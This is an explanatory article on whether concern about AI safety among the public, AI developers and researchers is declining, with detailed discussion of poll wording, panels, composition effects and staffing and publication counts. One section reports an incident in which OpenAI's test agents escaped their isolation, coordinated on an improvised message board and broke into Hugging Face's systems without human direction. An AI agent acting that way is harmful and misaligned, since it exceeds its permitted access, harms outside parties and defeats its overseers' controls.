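# Is concern for AI safety declining? The evidence on the public, AI developers and researchers

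## What does it mean for concern about AI safety to decline?

AI safety is the work and rules intended to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because humans lose control of it. It became widely debated in public after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes prose in conversation. Discussion of AI "exploded" from then on, according to *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’* (Edesess, 2026).

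Within six months, the heads of companies that build the technology were voicing alarm too. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside such dangers as pandemics and nuclear war, but signing did not commit them to any action. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, as well as Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The organisers kept the statement short because, as they wrote in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice fears about the most severe risks when there are so many others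 to discuss.

In 2024 and 2025, many commentators wrote that worry about AI safety had peaked and that the people who voiced it had lost the argument. Since July 2026, when AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, many have written the opposite. Both claims could be true of their own time, or both could be partly wrong, because "concern" and "AI safety" can each mean several things and the people supposed to be concerned could be any of several groups.

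### Concern, priority and commitment

*Concern* is people's reported belief that AI poses a serious risk, or their reported worry about it. *Priority* is how high someone ranks AI safety against the other things they care about. *Commitment* is action for safety that requires the actor to give something up, such as money, time, staff or an earlier release.

People can worry about AI without making it a political priority. In a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, a quarter of voters thought that humanity could go extinct and yet did not rank AI as an important issue. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect in their own lives. Someone can also consistently believe that AI might end the human race and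 still vote on the price of food, either because she has more immediate expenses or because she doubts that any candidate would do much about AI. The Benton Institute's *AI Regulation is Not a Priority for Americans* describes a similar gap in a November 2023 survey, in which 69% of American adults were concerned about the development of AI, but regulating its use came 11th of 15 priorities.

Priority is relative, so it is an unreliable sign of decline. If prices jump, AI safety falls on a voter's list of priorities even though her views on AI haven't changed.

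AI companies can warn of disaster while speeding up development. A year after Altman signed the extinction statement, Axios, in *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024), observed that he could still sound like a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, but that he "acts like an accelerationist". Accelerationists hold that the benefits of AI will be so vast that slowing it down would be a crime. This mismatch could mean that the warnings were never sincere, or that the concern is real but the companies aren't committed to acting on it. Big Technology's essay *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (September 2026) takes the second view. It says many people in the industry earnestly fear what they are building, even as OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both try to build AI that can improve itself, which would make development much faster.

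Employees' warnings of catastrophe are poor evidence of what their companies would give up by choice, because the employees decide to speak out, not the companies. The employees may even gain from it, for example through a book deal. Some would still call the warnings a commitment, since they may hurt the companies. Big Technology points out that such warnings lead politicians to call for hearings and pauses, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

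### Whose concern

Claims of decline also differ in whom they describe. There are three levels to keep apart:

- *society*, meaning the public and its governments;
- *organisations*, meaning AI developers, and above all the *frontier developers*, which train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- *individuals*, meaning the researchers who work on AI.

The evidence of concern differs at each level. For the public, it includes polls about what people fear and the bills legislators pass or drop. For developers, it includes the policies they publish, the staff they hire and lose, and whether they ship products on time or late. For researchers, it includes their survey answers, papers and job changes.

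The same event can lower concern at one of these levels while concern at another holds steady or rises. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company in May 2024, Axios wrote that OpenAI had lost its last influential leader known to question Altman's push to release AI fast. That is a reasonable claim about the organisation, but it is not evidence that Sutskever had become less worried. If the most worried people leave a company because they are worried, concern inside the company falls even though no one has become less concerned.

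Society is also an awkward level at which to measure concern, because it includes both voters and the governments that act for them. A government can lose interest in AI safety in the same year that its voters grow more afraid, so neither one's concern is a reliable measure of the other's.

### What "AI safety" covers

People who talk about AI safety may be concerned about different harms. Extinction-level risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Misuse means that people use AI to do damage, for example to design a biological weapon, attack computer networks or flood an election with fake videos. Everyday harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, can happen without malicious intent or superhuman AI.

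People disagree about whether all of this should be called "AI safety". According to TechTarget's *A look at risk of extinction from AI statement*, critics of the 2023 extinction statement replied that society should instead deal with the bias that AI already shows. Researchers who hold this view usually call their field "AI ethics". In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (late 2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely describes them as a separate camp that favours regulation, as the doomers do, but thinks the speed of AI progress has been overstated. Many of them dismiss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever humans can do and do it better, as science fiction or as a scam that distracts from immediate threats. By November 2026, "AI safety" had largely become the term for the work of people worried about extinction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community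 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the term as "near-monopolized" by a circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential (extinction-level) risks.

The distinction between harms matters for trends because attention to each can rise or fall separately. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* describes the public as moving from existential anxiety back to an older worry that new technology will upend work. If that were the only change, a pollster who asked about jobs would find concern rising, one who asked about extinction would find it falling, and one who asked about "AI" might find no change. A 2026 Fox News poll suggests that the opposite shift can also happen. It found 66% of registered voters concerned about AI, up from 56% in 2023, but described them as less afraid for their jobs and more worried about AI's general influence. We can't tell from either account which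 harm people had in mind when they said they were worried, because that depends on how the question was worded.

### The claim of decline in 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, Axios made the claim of decline about as flatly as anyone. It reported that Silicon Valley had settled on Altman's view that companies should spread AI widely and quickly so that society could benefit and adapt. The doomers' extinction scenarios, it said, looked more and more far-fetched as people got used to the limits and frustrations of existing tools. Axios judged that the dangers AI ethicists warned of had grown since ChatGPT appeared, yet companies had sidelined many ethicists and others had left in protest. The article therefore describes both groups losing influence inside the industry, though they worried about quite different harms, and it suggests that the fear itself was fading only in the case of extinction.

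Around the end of that year, Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, written by investors, also found the safety debate "much cooler" than in 2023. Its example was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had warned the US Congress about biological risks in 2023 and in 2024 published a 15,000-word essay on the good that AI could do. Some of its explanations fit a decline in concern. Many frightening predictions had not come true, companies needed to earn money, and with Donald Trump likely to return to the White House nobody wanted to appear opposed to American technological progress. Other explanations suggest the opposite. Britain had built a respected public institute for AI safety, the leading developers were letting government institutes test their most powerful models before release, and those developers now published "mountains" of safety research. People may argue less about a problem once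 somebody has started to work on it. If the testing requires some sacrifice from the developers, it shows more commitment to safety even though there is less talk about it.

Most writers on the subject treat the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, as the turning point for governments. It was the third in a series that began with the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, takes the change of name as the clearest sign of the shift, because the first summit had been about safety and "action" meant the adoption of AI. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) interprets the summit in the same way. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the heads of state that he had not come to talk about AI safety but about "AI opportunity"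 (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025).

More than 60 governments, including China's, and the European Union signed a declaration at the end of the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) uses the word "safety" in its headline but describes a call for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* lists the declaration's concerns as sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. The summit thus kept everyday harms on the agenda but dropped extinction. Not every government agreed that rules should give way. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes the French president, Emmanuel Macron: "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

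The summit is good evidence of what governments prioritised that winter, but weaker evidence that anyone had changed their mind. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, and Britain had also changed its government since hosting the first summit, so the speakers were largely new.

A last version of the claim came in the second half of 2025, when OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed many users and investors began to talk of an AI bubble. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, declared, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Lovely put this to 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton and Bengio, and found them as committed to their cause as before. Most had moved their forecasts of dangerous AI slightly further into the future, and some were relieved about it. Because Lovely sought out the movement's biggest names, his interviews cannot show whether less prominent believers had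 become less committed.

### The Hugging Face incident and the contrary claim

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using a computer as a person would. OpenAI had given the agents hard cybersecurity exercises, under weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products, and had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their exercises bypassed these barriers, traded messages on an improvised message board and searched for solutions on other companies' machines. No human had directed them to do this. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’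 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which reports the findings of two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know its full extent, and the tests resumed. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

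Press coverage changed within weeks. A Bloomberg article from September 2026, which the Greek site Insider.gr published in translation, describes both a decline in concern and its reversal. According to the article, the doomers had seemed to be losing for most of the previous two years, and most of the attention had gone to how AI might help or harm the economy. Since late July, the public had become aware of the doomers' fears. Other developers had admitted to similar incidents, Altman had told his staff that he was open to slowing down, and Amodei had publicly asked the whole field to do so. The Tribune's *TechTonic*, an overview from the same month, also reports a series of resignations, starting with Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic.

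Safety researchers' warnings grew even sharper that autumn. Mother Jones reported in November that people who used to place the worst dangers perhaps a decade away now spoke of the next few years. They drew mainly on a METR report that found AI development at Anthropic was moving, very roughly, twice as fast as before, mostly because AI models were doing part of the work. But Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, and OpenAI's own researchers found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. The same article calls the safety community a "small world" whose premises remain hotly contested, though it notes that some former sceptics have been partly persuaded. It therefore mostly shows that people who were already worried expect the danger sooner, not that more people are worried.

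The boldest claim that public concern is rising comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the previous year, and that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. A preference cascade is a chain reaction in which people voice an opinion they had kept to themselves because others have begun to voice it. If that is what happened in the autumn of 2026, reported concern could have climbed steeply even if people's private beliefs barely changed.

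## How can a change in concern be measured?

Concern cannot be observed directly, so every claim that it has risen or fallen rests on something people have said or done. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, hiring and staffing figures, publications, and AI developers' internal policies. Surveys come closest to measuring concern itself. The other three are better evidence of commitment, because salaries take money, research takes time, and binding rules limit what a developer can do. But any of these three can change while concern stays the same.

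### What a survey question measures

Changing the wording of a survey question can change the answers even if nobody's view has changed. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to estimate extinction-level risk, and the median answer was 5%. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* instead sorted the worries of nearly 4,000 AI researchers by topic. It concluded that most of them were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI rather than apocalyptic scenarios. Malicious use accounted for 10.6%.

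The same researcher could have contributed to both results. Someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe may still name fraud when asked an open question about her worries, because she reads about fraud every week. Her open answer shows what comes to mind, while a probability question asks her to put a number on something she may seldom think about. Neither answer is the "real" level of concern, but comparing a probability question from one year with an open question from the next would make fear of extinction seem to collapse. Measuring a trend requires the same wording each time, and preferably the same choice of answers.

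### Who answers: the Harvard event study

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what an audience believed before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares discussed his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from the moderator, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. He then took questions from the audience.

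Even before Soares spoke, the median audience member put extinction-level risk in the 40–60% band, about ten times the AI researchers' median of 5%. Some of this gap comes from how the question was asked. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" and offered seven bands, while AI Impacts specified no such assumption and let researchers enter any number. The two surveys were also separated by more than two years of rapid AI progress. The choice of average matters too. The researchers' mean was 16.2%, over three times their median, because a minority gave very high numbers. If only that minority became more frightened, the mean would rise but the median might not.

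Another question from the same evening is easier to compare with other surveys, because it used the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence, and in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Wording explains little of the difference between 93% and 40% at the same university. Age and date may explain part of it, as only four of the 89 people in the main analysis were undergraduates. But the audience had also chosen to spend an evening at a talk with that title, so it was not representative of any wider population.

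Attendees who had heard little about AI risk arrived with estimates similar to those of attendees who had heard a great deal. Familiarity with the argument therefore wasn't what drew worried people to attend, and a pollster couldn't have corrected this sample by adjusting for it.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their respondents selected themselves. Their figures can describe one audience, but they cannot show a change in concern when compared with 2023 figures for AI researchers.

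Selection also happens after invitations go out, because some people reply and others don't. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom are worried about AI. If half of the worried staff answer a survey on AI risk but only a tenth of the rest do, the replies come from 100 worried people and 80 others, so measured concern is 56% when the true figure is 20%. If only a quarter of the worried staff answer the next year, because they fear their employer could identify them, the result drops to 38% even though nobody's views have changed. A larger sample would not help, because the usual margin of error covers only chance differences in who is sampled, not people's reasons for answering.

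### A test case: the Movchan Agency survey

In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm, published a survey of people who work in AI. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the main result under the headline that 82% of AI workers "stay quiet on safety". 54% said they had stayed quiet more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity, the shares that many technology workers earn by staying with a company.

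The question was broader than the headline. The 82% said that they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability *or accuracy* concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. That would include an engineer who didn't mention that a chatbot gets refund dates wrong, as well as one who kept quiet about a model that could help to build a weapon.

"AI workers" is also a vague description of the sample. It could mean researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic, or the far larger number of people who fit other companies' models into accounting software. To treat the 82% as evidence about frontier developers, a reader would need to know how many respondents worked at one, how Movchan found the respondents and how it verified their jobs.

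Movchan, the PR firm that ran the survey, makes its money from press coverage, and alarming percentages reliably attract it. The firm also has a credibility problem. According to Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026), the news site Futurism found that the firm had pitched stories to journalists under the names of more than a dozen nonexistent publicists, some with AI-generated or stock photographs. The founder, Nadya Movchan, blamed a temporary purchase of ready-made email accounts that came with names and pictures, but journalists found such pitches dating back to 2025. PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026) adds that one headshot still had the watermark of a website that generates artificial faces. All this concerns the firm's pitching, not its data, so it doesn't make the survey false, but it is a good reason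 not to take any of the survey's details on trust.

Two other surveys about silence at work gave much lower figures. IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture* covers one by the software company GoTo, in which 31% of employees felt an "unspoken pressure" to keep quiet about AI-related mistakes. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes research by Writer, which sells AI to businesses, in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour. These figures don't refute the 82%, because they cover people who use AI at work and concern how employees feel now, whereas Movchan's question covered anything that had ever happened to them. An "ever" question nearly always gets a higher number, and a person's answer to it can only change from no to yes.

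A survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for the protection of employees in AI, comes closer to what is needed to study silence inside frontier developers. It is open only to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To exclude outsiders, AIWI controls how people reach the survey, includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and looks for contradictory or suspicious replies. It developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. However, checking identities is hard to reconcile with anonymity. AIWI promises participants "no metadata collection" but also explains that it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer. The survey asks about concerns and the barriers to raising them, so staff who have a concern have more reason to take part, which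 is the same bias as in the imaginary company above.

Even if the 82% were exactly right, it would not be evidence of decline, because people can only stay silent about a concern they have. A high figure is compatible with widespread or even growing concern that managers seldom hear about. Worry among these employees is also not new. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report whose co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". Only asking comparable staff the same question in 2024 and again in 2026 could show whether more of them now keep quiet.

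### Repeated cross-sections and panels

Pollsters have two main ways to repeat a question. They can ask a new sample each time, which is called a *repeated cross-section*, or ask the same people again, which is called a *panel*. Most published trends, including the Pew Research Center's series on Americans' attitudes to AI, compare one overall percentage with the next. Like a repeated cross-section, they show the net change in opinion but not how many people changed their minds.

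Comparing two cross-sections shows only the net change. If 100 people in a town of 1,000 start to worry about AI while another 100 stop, the cross-sections will show no change, though a fifth of the residents have changed their minds. Survey results also vary by chance. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, a result near 50% can be off by about three percentage points in either direction. Both surveys have this error, so the margin on the difference between them is larger, about 4.4 points, and a fall from 52% to 49% could easily be due to chance. The ten-point rise in concern that Fox News found between 2023 and 2026 would be well outside the margin for samples of that size.

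The Harvard study was a panel that lasted about an hour. Kestin and Soares matched 89 people's answers from before and after the talk, and the average estimate of extinction-level risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Two separate surveys of different people could also have found that rise, but only matching shows that 54 people kept their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it, and who those people were. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though two people are too few to establish a trend.

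Panels have weaknesses too. In this one, 40 of the 129 people who answered before the talk did not answer afterwards. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, results from the matched group overstate the talk's effect. Kestin and Soares concede that people may also feel some pressure to report a high number just after hearing a speaker argue for one, and the speaker was one of the two people running the study.

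Members of a long-running panel who are repeatedly asked about AI may start to follow the news about it and become less like everyone else. A panel that began in 2023 also leaves out everyone who entered the field later, and in a fast-growing profession that is a large share of people.

### Changed minds and changed membership

A group's average concern can fall because its members become less worried or because less worried people join it. The second is a *composition effect*. For example, a town full of pensioners has a higher death rate than a town full of students, even if people of any given age are equally likely to die in both. In 1955 the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two such rates into a part due to different death rates at each age and a part due to the different mix of ages. Her method works for any average, including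 average concern.

Divide the members of an organisation into groups. Let $s_{g1}$ be group $g$'s share of the members at the start and $s_{g2}$ its share at the end, and let $c_{g1}$ and $c_{g2}$ be the group's average concern at those times. The overall average at either time is each group's concern multiplied by its share, added up over the groups. The change in that average, from $C_1$ to $C_2$, is then

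$$C_2 - C_1 = \sum_g \frac{s_{g1}+s_{g2}}{2}\,(c_{g2}-c_{g1}) \;+\; \sum_g \frac{c_{g1}+c_{g2}}{2}\,(s_{g2}-s_{g1}).$$

The first sum measures how much concern changed within each group, weighted by the average of the group's starting and ending shares. The second measures how much each group's share changed, weighted by the average of its starting and ending concern. Using only the starting values as weights would leave a remainder whenever concern and shares changed together. Averaging splits that remainder equally between the two sums.

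A hypothetical developer has 100 employees. Sixty have a concern of 8 out of 10 and forty have a concern of 4, so the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. The company grows to 1,000 people, of whom 200 are at 8 and 800 are at 4, so the average is now 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8. Neither group's concern has changed, so the first sum is zero. The second sum is 8 × (0.2 − 0.6) + 4 × (0.8 − 0.4) = −3.2 + 1.6 = −1.6, which is the entire fall. The average fell even though nobody changed their mind and the number of highly concerned people rose from 60 to 200.

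The composition effect can even hide a movement in the opposite direction. This table takes the same growth in staff and varies what happens to concern within the groups:

| During the growth | New average | Change within groups | Change in shares | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group's concern changes | 4.8 | 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Both groups' concern rises by 1 | 5.8 | +1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
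| Only the more concerned group changes, falling by 1 | 4.6 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 |

In the middle row, both groups are more worried than before, but a survey of the whole company would still show that concern had fallen.

The result depends on how the analyst groups people. The groups have to be based on something other than concern, such as department or year of hiring. If they were based on concern, anyone who dropped from 8 to 4 would switch groups, and the formula would count a change of mind as a change in the groups' shares. A group's average can also change without anyone in it changing their mind. In the example, the less concerned group grows from 40 people to 800, so its new average depends almost entirely on recruits. Finding out whether the original 40 had changed their minds would require a panel, which surveys the same people again.

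A composition effect is a real change in the group. If four in five employees now have little concern about safety, they will probably affect what the company builds, whatever the other fifth think. The average of 4.8 is a fair description of the organisation, but it doesn't show that individuals have stopped worrying.

Changes in who belongs to a group affect measured concern much less for the public than for AI developers and researchers. A country's adult population changes by only a few per cent a year as some people reach adulthood and others die, so a large swing within a few weeks must come from people changing their answers or from a change in who responds to pollsters. AI companies and the AI research profession can double in size within a few years, so a change in membership is one of the first explanations to check for them.

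### Hiring and staffing

Staffing figures measure an organisation's commitment to safety more directly than a survey can, because money spent on a safety researcher can't also be spent on a product engineer. But a company may create a safety team because its managers have become more worried or because a customer or regulator demanded one.

The choice between counts and shares can determine whether concern appears to rise or fall. Suppose the imaginary developer's highly concerned employees are also its safety staff, and their number rises from 60 to 200 while their share of the company falls from 60% to 20%. An executive who announced that safety staff had more than tripled and a critic who replied that their share had fallen by two-thirds would both be right.

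Whether the number of safety staff or their share of the workforce is the better measure depends on what the staff do. If they mainly look for methods that work for every model, such as a reliable way to detect deception, 200 people are better than 60, whatever the size of the company. If they mostly check each product before release, their work grows with the number of products, and a falling share may leave more products unchecked. The share is also the better measure of priority, since priority is relative. But it can fall for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the opening of a large customer support office, so it is usually more informative to compare safety staff with technical staff alone than with all employees.

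Job titles are a poor guide to who does safety work. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may belong to a product team, while someone with "safety" in her title may work mostly on preventing spam. When a company closes a safety team and moves its members to other teams, they may continue the same work or stop. Headcounts also leave out computing power, and a large team without enough of it may be unable to run its experiments.

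A safety researcher's resignation, especially one with a public warning, gets much more press coverage than a new hire. The number of resignations is hard to interpret without the size of the team, since five departures are 25% of a team of 20 but 2.5% of a team of 200. Turnover on other teams in the same period is also a useful comparison, because AI researchers often change jobs for large sums of money. A resignation in protest is strong evidence that the person leaving is concerned, particularly if they give up shares to do it, but it lowers the average level of concern among those who remain.

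### Publications

Papers are evidence of what researchers spend their time on. They are public and dated, so anyone can recount them to check a result. They are weaker evidence of what researchers believe. Someone may work on AI safety because grants are available for it, and a colleague who is just as worried may work on medical imaging because she trained in it.

As with staff, the number of safety papers can rise while their share falls. If a field publishes 1,000 safety papers out of 50,000 in one year and 2,000 out of 200,000 a few years later, the number of safety papers has doubled but their share has halved, from 2% to 1%. Air Street Press wrote that leading developers were publishing "mountains" of safety research, which is a claim about quantity and could be true even if the share was shrinking. A shrinking share also doesn't imply that anybody left safety research, since the share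 will fall if thousands of chemists and economists start publishing papers that use AI.

Counts of AI safety papers usually rely on keyword searches, and small errors in the search can greatly distort the count. Suppose that 1,000 papers out of 100,000 are about AI safety, and that a search finds all of them but also wrongly includes 1% of the rest. That adds 990 papers, so about half of the results are not about safety. If the field then doubles to 200,000 papers while the number of safety papers stays at 1,000, the search returns 2,990 papers instead of 1,990, an apparent growth of 50%. Changes in vocabulary also distort the count, because researchers may start to use the word "safety" for work they once called "robustness" or "fairness", or may avoid it once it becomes politically awkward.

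A paper published this month may also reflect a decision made a year or more ago, so a sudden change in concern won't show up at once. Much of the relevant work is done by companies that choose what to release. If a developer stops publishing to protect trade secrets, its safety papers disappear from the count even if the research continues. Safety papers could also be overrepresented, since safety research is good for a company's reputation and may be easier to get past its lawyers than research on building better models.

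### Internal policy

The most important policies here are *safety frameworks*, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities in a model trigger which safeguards. Outsiders can compare successive versions line by line, so a framework is good evidence of what a company was prepared to promise on a given date. It is weaker evidence of what the company does, because staff may ignore a strict rule or follow a careful practice that no document mentions.

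A promise often requires no sacrifice until years after it is made. Suppose a company pledges to halt development if a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, at a time when no model comes close. For three years the pledge goes untested and the company looks committed. In the fourth year a model approaches the threshold and the company softens the wording. A chart of its written policies would show three years of steady commitment followed by a sudden drop, but the company's willingness to sacrifice anything might have been equally low throughout.

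Edits are hard to score for the same reason. A company might delete a rule because it no longer cares, because it has found a better safeguard, or because the rule never described what its staff did. Longer documents aren't necessarily stricter, as many of the added pages may be exceptions. The most informative questions are whether the new text allows something the old text forbade, and whether the company was about to do it.

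### Indicators, levels and biases

| Indicator | Level it bears on | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-section of the public | Society | A change in wording, or in who agrees to answer, looks like a change of view |
| Ranking of AI among political issues | Society | AI falls when another issue becomes more urgent |
| Panel | Individuals, or society if the panel represents the public | Members drop out, and newcomers are missing |
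| Survey of AI researchers | Individuals | Growth of the profession changes the average without changing minds |
| Survey of developers' staff | Organisations | Worried staff have more reason to answer, but also more to fear from it |
| Number of safety staff | Organisations | It tends to grow with the company, and job titles are unreliable |
| Safety staff as a share of all staff | Organisations | It falls when the company expands for unrelated reasons |
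| Resignations over safety | Individuals and organisations | The press reports departures but seldom hires |
| Number of safety papers | Individuals | It grows with the field, as do false hits in keyword searches |
| Safety papers as a share of AI papers | Individuals | Newcomers who apply AI to other subjects reduce it, and companies withhold research |
| Text of safety frameworks | Organisations | Promises cost nothing until a model approaches the threshold |

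## Is the public less concerned about AI than it was?

The Pew Research Center has the longest comparable series on American attitudes to AI. Every year since 2021, it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

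On Pew's measure, the public is no less concerned about AI than it was in 2023, and hardly more. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was new and AI was becoming a subject of public debate. Excitement fell from 15% to 10% over the same period and has stayed near that level.

The movements since 2023 are too small to tell apart from chance. Pew surveyed 3,488 people in 2026. With a simple random sample of that size, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Real polls are less precise, because pollsters give extra weight to answers from groups that are too small in the sample. The *design effect* is the factor by which this weighting increases the variance of a result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which also surveys Americans about AI through an online panel, calculated a design effect of 1.68. If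 Pew's is similar, its margin of error in 2026 was

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{1.68 \times \frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{3488}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about two points. The margin on the difference between two such surveys is about three points, so the rise from 50% to 52% could easily be luck. So could the slide from 52% to 50% before it. The 14-point jump in 2023 is more than four times the margin.

### Opposite movements by age

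The total has stayed flat since 2023 partly because two age groups moved in opposite directions. These are Pew's percentages of people who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Among adults under 30, concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, with most of the rise coming after 2024. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern peaked at 59% in 2023 and has fallen every year since, to 47%. This 12-point fall is the clearest sign of declining concern in the series, though McClain and Park focus on young adults.

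Results for one age group are less precise than those for the whole sample. If 500 of Pew's respondents were under 30, the margin of error on a change between two surveys would be about eight points, so the latest rise, from 47% to 55%, would be borderline. The 16-point rise since 2024 is much larger than that margin. For an age group that makes up a quarter of the sample, the margin would be about six points, half the fall among people aged 50 to 64.

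Turnover in who was eligible to be surveyed can't account for either change, although it is much faster within an age group than in the adult population. The under-30 group spans twelve years of age, so about a sixth of its members in 2026 had been too young to take part in 2024. If nobody else had changed their mind, and those who turned 30 had been typical of the group, 39% of the other five-sixths would still have been more concerned than excited. Even if every newcomer had also been more concerned than excited, the figure for the whole group would have reached only 49%.

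The same check works for the older group, which spans fifteen years. A fifth of its members in 2026 were in their late forties in 2023, when people aged 30 to 49 were 11 points less concerned than the group. Their arrival would lower the group's figure by about two points, so the other ten or so points of the decline must come from people changing their answers.

Whether the young are now the most worried age group depends on the question. In Pew's survey, people over 65 are still the most worried, by four points. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). But when the polling company YouGov (2026) asked people in the spring to pick from a list of feelings about AI, only 39% of under-30s picked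 "concerned", compared with 53% of those 65 and over. The young have become more negative about AI, but older people may be more willing to describe themselves as concerned.

### The dip in the Bentley-Gallup series

In another yearly survey, concern dipped while it stayed flat in Pew's. Since 2023, Bentley University and the polling company Gallup have asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the "more harm" share at 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The article gives no overall figure for 2024, but it describes the period up to 2025 as two years of improving attitudes. Among adults under 30, the "more harm" share was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

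Gallup's totals in 2025 suggested that concern was declining, while Pew's showed no change. Both can be right, because Gallup asks people whether AI does more harm than good, and Pew asks how they feel about its spread. Someone who thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good might have found a chatbot useful at work and decided by 2025 that the harm and the good were about equal. She could still have been more concerned than excited about where AI was heading.

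In 2025, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 31% thought it did more harm than good. If both surveys represent the same population, at least 19% of adults must have been more concerned than excited without believing that AI did more harm than good. The same calculation gives a minimum of 13% for 2026.

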